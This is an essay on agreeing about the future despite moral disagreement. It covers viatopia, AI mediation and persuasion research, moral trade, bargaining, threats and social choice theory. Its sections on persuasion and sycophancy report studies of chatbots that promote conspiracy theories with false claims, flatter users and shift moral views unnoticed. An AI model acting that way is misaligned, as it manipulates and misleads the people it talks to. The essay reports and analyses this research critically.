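*Viatopia* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) proposes that people who can't agree on the best future might still agree on a good place from which to look for it. A viatopia is a stage from which a society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. MacAskill compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

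MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but their ideals have usually looked terrible to later generations. "Protopians" solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks gives too little guidance when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once. For example, protopians might pursue quick cures for disease even if this harmed humanity's long-term future.

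Rawls used the term primary goods for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have them too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low levels of catastrophic risk. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values and let better arguments win over time. His list is provisional, and much of it consists of means that hedonists and preference theorists agree on today.

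A footnote makes the definition more exact. MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a version of the essay posted on a forum, requires a viatopia's expected value to be at least 50% of that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. But people with different values will calculate different expected values. Suppose a society has a 60% chance of ending up as the hedonist's ideal and a 40% chance of ending up as the preference theorist's, and that each thinks the other's ideal is worth 10% of their own. For the hedonist, the society's expected value is

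0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 10% = 64%,

so it is a viatopia. For the preference theorist it comes to 46%, so it is not. With ten such views, each equally likely to prevail, everyone would get 19% and nobody would call it a viatopia. If people thought each other's ideals 90% as good as their own, every one of these societies would pass easily. The proposal therefore works best for people like Mia and Tom, unless opposing groups can divide the future's resources between them, which a later section discusses.

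Several readers of the forum version raised similar doubts. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes on philosophy, replied that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a society can't just arrange for the better ones to win. He thinks that would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough that everyone accepted it. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's analogy with education is a partial answer, since parents often know that school is good for a child whose future they can't foresee. But the analogy works because education is useful for most careers, and nobody knows whether any state of society is similarly useful for reaching most utopias.

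Mathers also noticed that the essay never mentions concentrated power or wealth, a striking omission from a list of what a good waystation needs. *Better Futures* does list preventing autocracy among the ways to keep options open. The same issue came up when another reader, Simon, suggested that competitive markets with the right taxes might be enough. The philosopher Toby Ord answered that an efficient market can leave one person with a wonderful life and 8 billion in misery. Simon agreed that the plan had to include redistribution, but how much to redistribute is one of the questions viatopia was supposed to leave until later.

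Tristan Katz objected to the timing. He argued that if the transition to superintelligence is as dangerous as MacAskill thinks, the priority is to delay it, and a hopeful vision might mislead people. MacAskill could largely agree, since *Better Futures* lists slowing the growth of AI's abilities as one way to keep society's options open. But supporting a delay would put him in conflict with anyone who, like Bostrom in his paper on timing, counts how many years people now alive will live, because an 80-year-old could die before the delay ends.

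For many disputes, postponement is still valuable. Ending poverty and avoiding extinction would be good on nearly every view, and people could then argue about bliss and projects with better information than anyone has now. If their values still differed, they would face the same choice with far more power to act on it. Another forum commenter, charbel raphael, would combine viatopia as a shared culture with local experiments and a budget for urgent problems, but notes that shared values usually come from history rather than design.

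Other disputes can't wait, because a society takes a side in them whatever it does. If it keeps open the option of replacing humanity with AI, it rejects the view that humans must always remain in charge, and if it rules the option out, it rejects Page's view. It would also have to decide whether to run billions of AI workers in the meantime. If those workers can suffer, they will already have suffered by the time the society decides whether their suffering matters.

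## AI as mediator and persuader

A society that can't postpone a decision may hope that AI will help its members agree in time. Eight weeks of debate hardly changed the views of the experts on extinction, but conversations with AI lasting a few minutes have changed people's views on conspiracy theories, elections and everyday morality. AI has also written statements that people on opposite sides of an issue were willing to endorse. Whether any of this resolves a disagreement depends on how the change came about.

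### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the system, which Google DeepMind built from two language models. Like a mediator who visits each party in a separate room, it deals with every participant in private. A round takes about 15 minutes:

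1. Around five people each write a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. The other model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings like votes in an election, using a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
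5. Participants rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system then writes revised statements that take the criticisms into account, and participants vote again.

In all, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to write group statements. These mediators received some training and were offered a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The AI's advantage over these amateurs was modest, and professional mediators might have done better. The human mediators also had no critique stage. In the other experiments, participants preferred the statement revised after critiques to the original about two-thirds of the time.

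Participants' own positions moved too. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement in a group as the gap between the percentages on each side, and it rose by about eight points on average. One person switching to the majority in a group of five raises it by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch for every five groups. In the first of three large sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. Groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so private mediation may matter more than whether the mediator is an AI.

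People can endorse a statement without changing their minds. Participants reported that their view had not changed in 60% of rounds, and that it had moved closer to the group's in 30%. The researchers point out that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly.

Some of those who moved may have followed the majority, since the larger side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the smaller side in 20% to 26%. But a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, provides some evidence against this explanation. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%, while neither side gained on Brexit. The two positions that gained support both started without a majority. Most people would also place them on opposite sides of politics,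 so a simple political bias in the system is an unlikely cause too.

Critics have mostly questioned the aim. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* (2025), the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suspect that participants trusted the system because they thought it objective and did not understand design choices such as the ranking method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A system that selects statements for endorsement may also favour ones too vague to object to. If a group shares a false belief, the system may repeat it in a well-written statement, because it doesn't check facts.

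### Later mediators

No one appears to have independently replicated these results yet. A follow-up essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), explains that designers can choose how the system counts the predicted votes. One rule gives everyone equal weight, while another, tried in an earlier version, considers only the most dissatisfied person. The same five opinions could therefore lead to different "common ground", depending on a choice about fairness that the participants didn't make.

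Newer systems often leave the writing to people. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss policies such as work requirements for Medicaid. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason, without arguing for anything. Their discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than those of people who had watched an unrelated video, and the lead was nearly as large over people who had answered similar questions in writing. The benefit was largest in groups that disagreed. A language model scored the discussions on things like justifying claims and respecting counterarguments, so scores could rise without anyone agreeing more.

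Questions may also soften extreme views. *Beyond argumentation*, which describes two experiments with 5,000 participants, found that extreme positions on a gun policy softened more when a chatbot asked people to spell out their supporting arguments than when people did reflective writing.

*Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, since even a very fast mediator still needs participants to read, write and come back. But AI representatives may agree more readily than the people they stand for. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of AI agents replayed human discussions and reached full consensus far more often than the humans had.

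### Changing beliefs about facts

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in which people discussed a conspiracy theory with GPT-4, which tailored its counterarguments to each person. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that belief in the theories fell by 20%. This seemed to show that people will give up false beliefs when someone patiently answers their particular reasons for holding them.

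But the same technique can spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for it or against it. These are the average changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100, with the share of the AI's claims that a fact-checking system rated clearly false:

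| AI system | Arguing for the theory | False claims | Arguing against it | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

The standard safeguards made little difference, but instructing the AI to use accurate arguments removed most of its ability to mislead people while barely reducing its ability to correct false beliefs. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. Without such limits, people could not be relied on to tell a misleading AI from one that corrected false beliefs. They rated the AI that argued for conspiracy theories as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against them, and no more biased.

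### Changing political attitudes

Political attitudes move by similar amounts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a control group, and models told to offer facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

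The AI tended to be less accurate when it was more persuasive. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted people's views by an estimated 15.9 points, but 29.7% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments run during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. An AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates shifted voters' preferences by more than video adverts usually do. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of the paper. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so they could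 prepare some resistance (Nature Asia, 2025).

AI now outperforms expert human persuaders, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and had weeks to prepare. Among people who began opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

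Whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

A single conversation is therefore unlikely to create a lasting consensus, but many people talk to AI every week, and nobody has yet measured the effect of years of repeated conversations. The result would depend on who controls the persuasive AI systems. If rival parties had equally persuasive systems, much of their influence might cancel out. If one company decided which positions its widely used model would argue for, opinion could drift towards that company's views, and a later survey might record this as growing agreement.

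### Beliefs or values

Few experiments separate changes in values from changes in beliefs. In the 2025 experiments, facts persuaded people more than arguments recast to fit their moral values. Recasting arguments also worked less well than simply telling the AI to be persuasive. This suggests that most of the change came through beliefs. Similarly, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes a study in which a conversation with AI weakened people's beliefs that eating meat is necessary and natural but left other beliefs about meat unchanged.

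A small experiment in Hong Kong comes closer to testing values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a stricter judgment if the rating was low and a more lenient one if it was high. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes were still there two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation. The researchers take this to mean that participants hadn't noticed its influence.

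The result is less secure than it looks because extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle by chance, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. Ratings did not change after the neutral conversations, but this is a weak comparison because the ratings for those scenarios averaged 5.4, already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out chance drift as the explanation, but a stronger test would have the chatbot push some people away from the middle. People may also have changed their minds about the manager rather than about nepotism.

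When an AI changes people's moral views, its reasons may have little to do with it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) distinguishes being convinced by an AI's reasons from deferring to the AI. In one of the paper's studies, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, though absurd reasons may have put people off. If that holds more widely, two people who come to agree on a moral question by taking an AI's advice may never have weighed the same argument, or any argument.

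### Chatbots that agree with everyone

Most people are more likely to encounter sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, than an AI instructed to change their minds. Sycophancy can drive people's views apart. In an earlier section, two people put the chance that AI's benefits would spread widely at 80% and 20%, and honest wage reports brought them closer. Suppose instead that each has a chatbot that picks out reports favouring its user's view, and that each user considers such a report three times as likely if that view is right as if it is wrong. If both reason correctly from the one report they see, the first person moves to 92% and the second to 8%, widening the gap between them from 60 points to 85.

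*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses this mechanism mathematically and tests it by asking people to discover a hidden rule about numbers. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as one told to supply confirming examples, and users' confidence rose by 5.4 points on average. Random examples that fitted the true rule were more useful because they could surprise people.

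In two studies with 1,604 participants, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became less willing to repair it. Flattery may have a similar effect in politics, judging by the title of a 2025 paper by Steve Rathje and colleagues, "Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence", which *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites.

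Evidence from ordinary political conversations is less clear. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading models that were not instructed to persuade. They compared the results with those of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. On average, the chatbots moved opinion in similar directions to the polls, but they did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, as the polls had. The spread of opinion grew slightly after the chatbot conversations, though not by significantly more than in a control group that talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, since a chatbot may challenge people less than a fellow citizen would, but they did not test this.

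### Writing with AI

AI can also make people's stated opinions more alike without any argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one answer. Its suggestions changed both what people wrote and what they said they believed in a later survey. Warning people may not help much, since Teng and colleagues cite a more recent study in which biased assistants shifted attitudes even among users who knew about the bias.

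If millions of people used assistants with the same leaning, their opinions might converge on it. Competition between companies might not prevent this, because the six models in *DeliberationBench* influenced people in very similar ways. *Reactive Writers* (2026) also cites evidence that people who write with AI use more predictable language, so their posts may sound more alike even when their views differ.

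People's writing can converge in style without converging on moderate views. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs with and without AI, and 11,091 others read them. Writers seemed more opinionated, competent and privileged when they used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI's version after learning about them. Anyone who judges public opinion from what people post could therefore mistake the effects of a few AI models for what their users believe.

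### Two tests for agreement

The test from the first section is whether a person would still endorse her new view if she knew how she had come to hold it. On its own, this test is too easy to pass. Nora passed it even though her AI adviser had steered her. A useful second test is whether the same method could have led her just as easily to the opposite view. If so, her new view depends on the persuader's aim and owes little to the reasons in its favour.

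Costello and colleagues' experiments allow a rough version of both tests. About 91% of the conspiracy theories were false, so a method that responds to good reasons should be much more persuasive when arguing against them than for them. Standard GPT-4o was only 1 point more effective when arguing against them, which fails the second test. When it was instructed to be accurate, the advantage grew to 6.4 points. It still increased belief by 4.6 points when it argued for a theory, perhaps because a careful selection of true facts can mislead.

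For the first test, the researchers told people when the AI had misled them, then used a second AI conversation to correct its false claims. In the version without safeguards, belief in the theories fell by 19 points, ending about 6 points below where it had started. One participant who had been 49% sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour became 99% sure after talking to standard GPT-4o, then 10% sure after the correction. People gave up the new beliefs after learning how they had arisen, but the correction was also a persuasive conversation with an AI. A cleaner test would show people the AI's instructions and a list of its false claims, then ask for their opinion again without further argument.

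The election experiments fail the second test, since AI could win support for either candidate. Some voters may still have changed their minds legitimately. For example, a voter who learned something true and important about a candidate's record might keep her new preference after reading how the AI had chosen its arguments. The second test assesses only the method of persuasion, so the first is still needed to assess whether a particular person's change of mind was legitimate.

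The Habermas Machine does better, though not perfectly. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. Groups shown more statements favouring one side were not clearly more likely to move toward it, so the system does not seem to have pushed them. To answer Cohen and Kugelberg, the organisers could explain how the system ranks and selects statements, then check whether people still endorse the winning statement.

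The second test is harder to apply to values, because there can be good reasons on both sides. A system that makes one person care more about liberty and another more about equality may have given each of them a good reason. A fairer version of the test would let everyone hear the best case for both values, with half hearing the case for liberty first and half the case for equality first. If people's final views depended on the order, the method would be producing those views. If the order made no difference, and people kept their views after reading the system's instructions, they would have a good claim to have changed their minds for reasons, even if they still disagreed with each other.

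## Compromise without agreement

People who still disagree after hearing the best case for every side can sometimes make a deal that both sides welcome. Annie and Bob's deal over recycling and litter was one such moral trade, and Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) examines how others could work. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering, and she gives about $100 a year to the poor. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor, thinks animals don't matter morally, and eats meat mostly for convenience. They agree that he will give up meat and she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul makes a small sacrifice that sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, though neither has changed the other's mind.

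Even opponents can trade if they share some other cause. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Both also admire the charity Oxfam, so they could give it the $2,000 instead of cancelling each other out. The deal can work even if each thinks their own campaign achieves twice as much per dollar as the other's. Rebecca would then see the two campaign donations as worth a net $500 to her side. She should accept the deal if she thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign, and the same is true for Christopher.

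Sometimes a gamble benefits both sides when no single option would. Suppose two people can spend an afternoon on separate projects, which each values at 5, or work together on one person's project, which its owner values at 10 and the other person values at 4. Each would rather work alone than help with the other's project. But if they toss a coin to choose which project to work on together, each has an expected value of 7.

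People have already built markets for such deals. During the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites helped voters in safe and swing states exchange votes. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a swing state could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. A federal appeals court later ruled in favour of such swaps. In 2012 another site, Repledge, planned to match donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send both to charity. It closed before making any trades, probably because of unresolved questions about election law.

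### What advanced AI could add

Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian without the deal. A deposit can deal with cheating, but no contract can establish what Paul would have done otherwise, and he may not know himself.

Forethought expects superintelligence to make trade much easier. AI representatives could search for deals for a very long time at little cost and make contracts that nobody can break. An AI could also confirm to Victoria that Paul eats no meat without revealing anything else about his life.

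An advanced AI would have more trouble working out what someone would have done without the deal, because the prospect of payment can change how people behave. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord thinks this could use up much of the gain from moral trade in some areas, though people would stop making offers if they saw that the offers did more harm than good.

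AI would also end some trades. Investors often trade shares because their forecasts differ, and they would do so less if they all had the same excellent advice. Trades based on different values would continue. For example, people who care most about those now alive might take more resources soon and leave more of the later resources to people who count every generation equally.

### Dividing one unit of resources

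How well both sides can do depends on how much they want and whether the same resources can serve both. Suppose two groups each own half of all the resources humanity will ever have.

Suppose one group, the villagers, want peaceful lives on a few planets and need only 1% of the resources to get everything they want. The other group, the expanders, value resources linearly, so twice as much is always twice as good. If the villagers keep 1% and give the expanders the rest, the villagers still reach 100% of their best outcome, and the expanders reach 99% of theirs. The villagers lose nothing, so a small favour in return should be enough to persuade them. In Forethought's version, people with ordinary values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get every other galaxy within reach.

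Suppose hedonists want minds in constant bliss, and scholars want minds that make discoveries. Both groups value resources linearly, and neither values what the other wants. If they split the resources evenly, each group gets 50% of the value it would get from having them all, and no trade can make both better off.

The hedonists and scholars could do better than an even split of resources if somebody designed minds that were both blissful and wise. If each group thought such minds 80% as good as its own ideal, using all the resources for them would give each group 80% of the value it would get from having everything, compared with 50% from an even split. Any mixed good that both groups rate above 50% would also beat an even split.

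| Groups | Use of resources | Share of its best outcome that each group gets |
|---|---|---|
| Villagers and expanders | 1% for villagers, 99% for expanders | 100% and 99% |
| Hedonists and scholars, no mixed good | 50% each | 50% and 50% |
| Hedonists and scholars, mixed good rated at 80% | All for the mixed good | 80% and 80% |

Forethought doubts that good mixtures will often exist for groups that value resources linearly, because each group's ideal is likely to be very specific. Similar values can make trade harder. Two religions that each want everyone to worship their own god have little to offer each other, since nobody can worship both gods at once. Either religion could make a good deal with environmentalists, though.

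Most people today are probably more like the villagers, but great wealth could shift their spending towards wants that have no limit. Forethought points out that a bargain could satisfy such people cheaply now, but not after they had become very rich.

The villagers also reach 100% only if they don't mind what the expanders do. If the expanders filled a galaxy with suffering workers, a villager who cared about those workers would be far from satisfied. She might still get what she wants by trade, because the villagers could offer the expanders their spare 49% of all resources on condition that they treat their workers well. The expanders would accept if they gained more from the extra resources than they lost by treating the workers well.

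### Bargaining power

Two groups may both gain from a deal and still disagree about how to divide the gain. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such cases. The groups work out how much each side would gain from each possible deal compared with having no deal, multiply the two gains, and choose the deal with the highest product.

If two sides are dividing 100 units and get nothing without a deal, Nash's rule gives them 50 each. But if one side could get 40 without a deal, it gets 70, since each side then gains 30. Likewise, when the hedonists and scholars own equal shares of the resources, the rule gives each group 80% of its best outcome. If the hedonists own 90% and the scholars 10%, the hedonists get about 94% of their best outcome and the scholars 25%. Both groups still gain from the deal, but the scholars do much worse than they did with equal shares, although neither group's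 values have changed.

A bargain takes the starting distribution of resources as given, even if that distribution is what people disagree about. If hedonists start with 90% of the resources, an egalitarian who thinks they have no right to that share won't consider the result fair just because both sides agreed to it. People who own nothing might get nothing. Forethought therefore considers concentrated power one of the main obstacles to reaching a good future through trade. If only a few people hold power, most moral views, perhaps including the best one, may have no one to bargain for them.

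Even when power is spread widely, a majority can ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit although the drugs are arguably not very harmful. Likewise, a large majority of villagers with a vague dislike of space travel could vote to keep everyone at home, depriving the expanders of almost everything they want. The expanders could offer something in return for permission, but only if the rules allowed it. Small parties in legislatures already make similar trades when they support several of the government's bills in return for the one policy they care about most.

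### Threats

Threats are a more serious danger because they can make things worse than if the two sides had never met. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals might threaten to mistreat many of them unless a person who does care gives him her resources. Whether she gives in or refuses, the world is worse by her standards than it would be without him.

Nash's rule does not protect against threats. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 units and neither would get anything without a deal, but one can threaten damage that the other counts as a loss of 40. The rule gives the threatening side 70 units, the same as if it had 40 of its own to fall back on.

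Carrying out even a few threats could ruin an otherwise good future. If threats use up a share t of all resources, the rest produce good things, and a unit of bad counts w times as much as a unit of good, the value of the future is

(1 − t) − w × t.

Here are the results when t is 1%:

| How much more bads count than goods (w) | Value of the future |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 10 | 89% |
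| 100 | −1% |

If bads count a hundred times as much as goods, the 1% outweighs the other 99%, and the future is worse than nothing. MacAskill roughly estimates that bads deserve 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods, which would mean losing between 5% and 11% of the value. Someone could arrive at a higher weight because she thinks preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, or because she values both equally but believes suffering takes far fewer resources to produce.

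Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be unwilling to make threats but willing to give up most of their resources to prevent harm. The law punishes threats of violence and can release people from contracts signed under duress, but it has never ruled out every harmful threat, and rival groups might not agree on which threats to prohibit. AI could help to detect and punish threats. But if it can ensure that people keep their promises, it might also ensure that they carry out their threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who say they have not studied threats in depth, think preventing them is worth considerable sacrifice.

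### Arrow's theorem

A government could try to avoid bargaining by combining everyone's preferences with a fixed rule, such as majority voting. Suppose three voters have to choose between building superintelligence now, pausing, and banning it:

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build | Pause | Ban |
| 2 | Pause | Ban | Build |
| 3 | Ban | Build | Pause |

Voter 3 wants a ban, but thinks a pause would be worst because it would drive the work into secret projects. Voters 1 and 3 prefer building to pausing, voters 1 and 2 prefer pausing to banning, and voters 2 and 3 prefer banning to building. So whichever option is chosen, a majority would prefer another. If they vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, whoever sets the order decides the result. The ban wins if the first vote is between building and pausing, but building wins if the first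 vote is between pausing and banning.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a rule for combining people's rankings might have to meet:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always ranks the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never in a circle.
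- It follows the Pareto principle, so it sides with any unanimous preference.
- There is no dictator, meaning no one person whose preferences always prevail.
- How the rule ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Each condition looks reasonable, but Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five when there are more than two options. More intelligence will not get around the proof, just as it will not get around Sen's paradox about the two readers. A society can only choose which condition to give up. Majority voting violates the second. Voting systems that award points for each place in a voter's ranking violate the last, so adding a hopeless candidate can change which of the others wins. Arrow called his conditions value judgments, and people with different values may want to keep different ones.

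In practice, the conflict may not arise. If all voters place the options on a line from fastest to slowest, and like an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting never produces a cycle. Voter 3 causes the cycle here by preferring both extremes to the middle. Better evidence about whether pauses lead to secret projects might change her ranking and end the cycle.

### Harsanyi's weights

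Arrow's theorem uses only the order in which people rank options, because he thought it made no sense to compare the strength of different people's preferences. A rule that could make such comparisons would have more to work with. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a society in which everyone ranks gambles by their expected value, and the government does the same when it ranks them on everyone's behalf. He showed that if the government also follows unanimous preferences, it must judge outcomes by a weighted sum,

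W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

where each u is one person's value for the outcome and each a is the weight that person gets.

The theorem does not specify the weights, and the outcome can depend entirely on them. Suppose launching an AI system is worth +10 to a bold person and −6 to a cautious one. With equal weights, the total is +4 and the government launches. But values have no common unit, so we could describe the cautious person's preferences just as accurately by doubling all her numbers. The total would then be −2, and the government would not launch.

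Sen objected that Harsanyi's numbers describe only how people choose between gambles, and need not measure how well off anyone is. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) partly answer this objection in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They suppose that an observer already judges risk-free outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare, and that these judgments can be extended to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. They prove, under some technical assumptions, that anyone else who meets those conditions must use a weighted version of the same sum. They acknowledge that the weights need not be equal.

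Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, held that the more people know about each other, the more the weights rest on facts instead of value judgments. An advanced AI that understood minds well enough might therefore help by showing that the cautious person would suffer more from a launch than the bold one would from a delay. It could not show whether people who are already badly off deserve extra weight, or whether animals, digital minds and future generations deserve any. The theorem also assumes that everyone accepts the same odds. If they don't, the government may act on the kind of spurious agreement that Mongin warned about.

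### AI for people with different values

AI developers face the same problem when they decide how a system should behave towards millions of people who disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) argues that they should look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, not for the true moral theory. Even if someone discovered the true theory, he says, they probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building it into powerful AI would mean imposing it on people who don't accept it. He considers three ways to find such principles.

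One approach is to look for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are Gabriel's main example, since some people defend them because life is sacred and others because they reduce harm. Unlike spurious agreement, this kind of agreement does not depend on anyone's mistaken forecast. But the most widely accepted rights, such as protection from violence, only rule out certain actions. Rights to food or health care would give AI more guidance, but fewer people accept them. People can also agree on a word without agreeing on its meaning. A review of 84 sets of AI guidelines found that they converged on five principles, including fairness, but people may disagree about whether fairness means unbiased procedures or a fair share of the benefits.

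Another way is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know who they are or what they believe. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want humans to keep some control, and might insist that it benefit the worst off. How strongly they would insist depends on their attitude to risk. Suppose they must choose between a society in which everyone consumes 10 units and one in which half consume 100 and half consume 2. By the earlier measure of risk aversion, someone with a γ of 1 would choose the unequal society and someone with a γ of 2 the equal one. Rawls wanted the veil to hide people's attitudes to risk as well, but then whoever designs the thought experiment has to decide how cautious the people behind the veil should be.

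The last way is to combine people's views by voting or some other rule, which again raises the problem Arrow identified. Gabriel prefers voting on broad principles after public discussion to having AI continually add up everyone's preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly favours principles that come from fair public deliberation and that people actively endorse. It adds that the right principles may vary somewhat with local customs, and that developers' early design choices matter a great deal.

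Later researchers have tried to build AI that reflects a range of values, an approach called pluralistic alignment. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the usual training methods erase legitimate differences by fitting a model to people's average preferences. For example, if 60% of the people who rate a model's answers like blunt medical advice and 40% like gentle advice, the model may learn to be blunt with everybody. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls this a "Tyranny of the Majority".

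*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes three ways a model could reflect disagreement, which Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model could set out the full range of reasonable answers. It could answer from a moral standpoint the user chooses, such as Catholic or utilitarian. Or it could match the views of a population, so that if 60% of people favour legalisation, about 60% of its answers do too. Researchers have shown that models can produce such varied answers, but an app may still blend them into one voice before users see them. The paper suggests presenting them as separate voices that users can challenge.

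All three require somebody to choose which answers are reasonable, which standpoints a user may pick, or which population to match. They also suit advice better than action, because two people can get different advice about euthanasia but their country can have only one law on it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that pluralism matters even more for AI agents, which often act for several parties at once. It presents letting each party set its own target as a way to avoid combining everyone's values into one ranking. This works well unless the targets conflict, in which case the agents need a way to decide between them.

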